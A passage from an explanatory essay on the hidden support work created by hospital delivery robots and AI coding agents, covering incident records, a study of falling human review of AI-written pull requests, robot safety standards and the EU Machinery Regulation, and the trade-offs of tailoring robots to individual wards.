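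| Pauses and emergency stops, with reasons | Porters in Aabenraa avoiding a wait for the elevator |
| Complaints from people who don't use the robot | The mail carrier's scooter in Odense |
| Near misses as well as injuries | The worker wedged into an elevator corner in Tacoma |

Keeping records is support work too. If two robots make 41 trips a day between them and staff spend ten seconds on a form at each end, the forms take about 14 minutes of staff time a day. Recording only the exceptions would be quicker, but people forget them, and some of the Australian nurses denied using workarounds that researchers had watched them use. Someone should therefore follow the robots for a day every few months.

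Managers should be careful about turning any of these figures into targets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded wards for using their robot might encourage staff to send it on unnecessary trips, such as delivering candy.

Hospitals could also pool their reports. In US aviation, pilots send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar scheme for robots would let a hospital in Ohio learn about an elevator problem at a hospital in Tacoma before buying robots. Someone would have to pay for it, and voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

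### The load on people who review agents' work

Software agents also create support work, because people have to check what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of completed pull requests.

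The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the number of proposed changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. If 11% of changes had no human review before and 32% of three times as many had none afterwards, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so reviewers weren't necessarily getting lazier. The company's measure of success included all the new changes but not how much review they received.

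Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. The best argument for this is that quality held up on the available measures. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and problems that take longer to appear. The data also came from a single company with unlimited AI budgets, which didn't randomly assign developers to use AI.

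He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A stricter version would stop agents from starting new work while the review queue is too long, much as a dispatcher can hold back robots until staff are free. Under that rule, the company would probably have taken longer to double its output. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how many of the unreviewed changes were worth having.

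### What standards and the law require

A 1989 European directive already requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology, but not to reach agreement with them. The directive applied to the Danish hospitals, and it didn't prevent the conflict in Sønderborg.

The rules for robots themselves deal mostly with physical safety, with some exceptions.

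| Rule | Whom it addresses | Beyond collisions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014), a voluntary safety standard for personal care robots | Mainly makers | Mental stress and wrong autonomous decisions as possible hazards |
| ISO 31101 (2023), a voluntary standard for services that use robots | Organisations that run the robots | A management system for assessing risks and learning from incidents |
| EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 | Mainly makers, by law | Psychological stress, tampering and remote supervision |

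The Machinery Regulation goes furthest. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must let a supervisor receive information from it remotely, stop and restart it, or move it to a safe position. Certain machines with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a way the operators can understand. But the regulation defines operators as people who perform tasks such as running, cleaning, repairing or moving the machine, which excludes a porter stuck behind a robot or a visitor waiting for the elevator.

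ISO 31101 is closer to what the hospital cases call for, because it covers the organisation that uses the robot. A hospital that followed it would have to assign clear responsibilities and review what went wrong. But the standard is about safety, so a hospital could meet it with a robot that wastes ten minutes of a porter's day without endangering anyone.

In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) found that healthcare robots often fall between the rules for medical devices and other norms, such as the ISO standard for personal care robots. They want safety to also cover cybersecurity, mental health and effects on society, and they argue that efficiency alone shouldn't decide whether a robot is needed.

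Cybersecurity clearly belongs in safety rules, as the security flaws in the TUG showed. It is less clear that delays and interruptions do, because an inspector can't easily judge how many minutes of a porter's time a meal delivery is worth. They probably belong in the purchase contract and in agreements with staff, where the people affected can bargain over them. This would protect staff less in hospitals where they have little bargaining power.

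### The case against local tailoring

Consulting staff and adjusting instructions for each ward could make robots so expensive to introduce that hospitals give up on useful ones. A maker with 150 customers, each with 20 wards, would have to maintain 3,000 sets of instructions, and couldn't send every customer the same update, as Aethon did with its security fixes. The delay would also be hard on some staff. The older kitchen workers in Sønderborg, who relied on the robots to pull heavy carts, would have had to keep pulling the carts themselves while managers consulted the porters.

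Local habits can also be bad. Before Moxi arrived, one Texas ward may have been skipping linen changes, and a robot tailored to that ward would have kept skipping them. Yale New Haven had to remind employees to let patients use the elevators first. A robot that learned by watching people there might have learned to stay in the elevator when a patient needed it. People who would lose time because of a robot could also use consultation to block it, even if it helps everyone else.

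These are good arguments against adjusting everything. Some rules can be the same everywhere, such as taking only empty elevators and calling for help after a few minutes without progress. They need little consultation because hardly anyone would want the opposite. Each ward could choose a few settings, perhaps the volume, the delivery hours and how long the robot waits. Three settings on each of 20 wards are manageable, and a software update can preserve them.

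Consultation doesn't have to give anyone a veto either. Managers can hear that porters will lose ten minutes a day and still decide that the kitchen needs the robots more, as long as they say so and offer the porters something in return. They may also decide that the porters should change. Driving trucks fast past pedestrians in a basement could be dangerous with or without robots, and a robot programmed to keep out of the trucks' way would make it easier for the porters to keep doing it.
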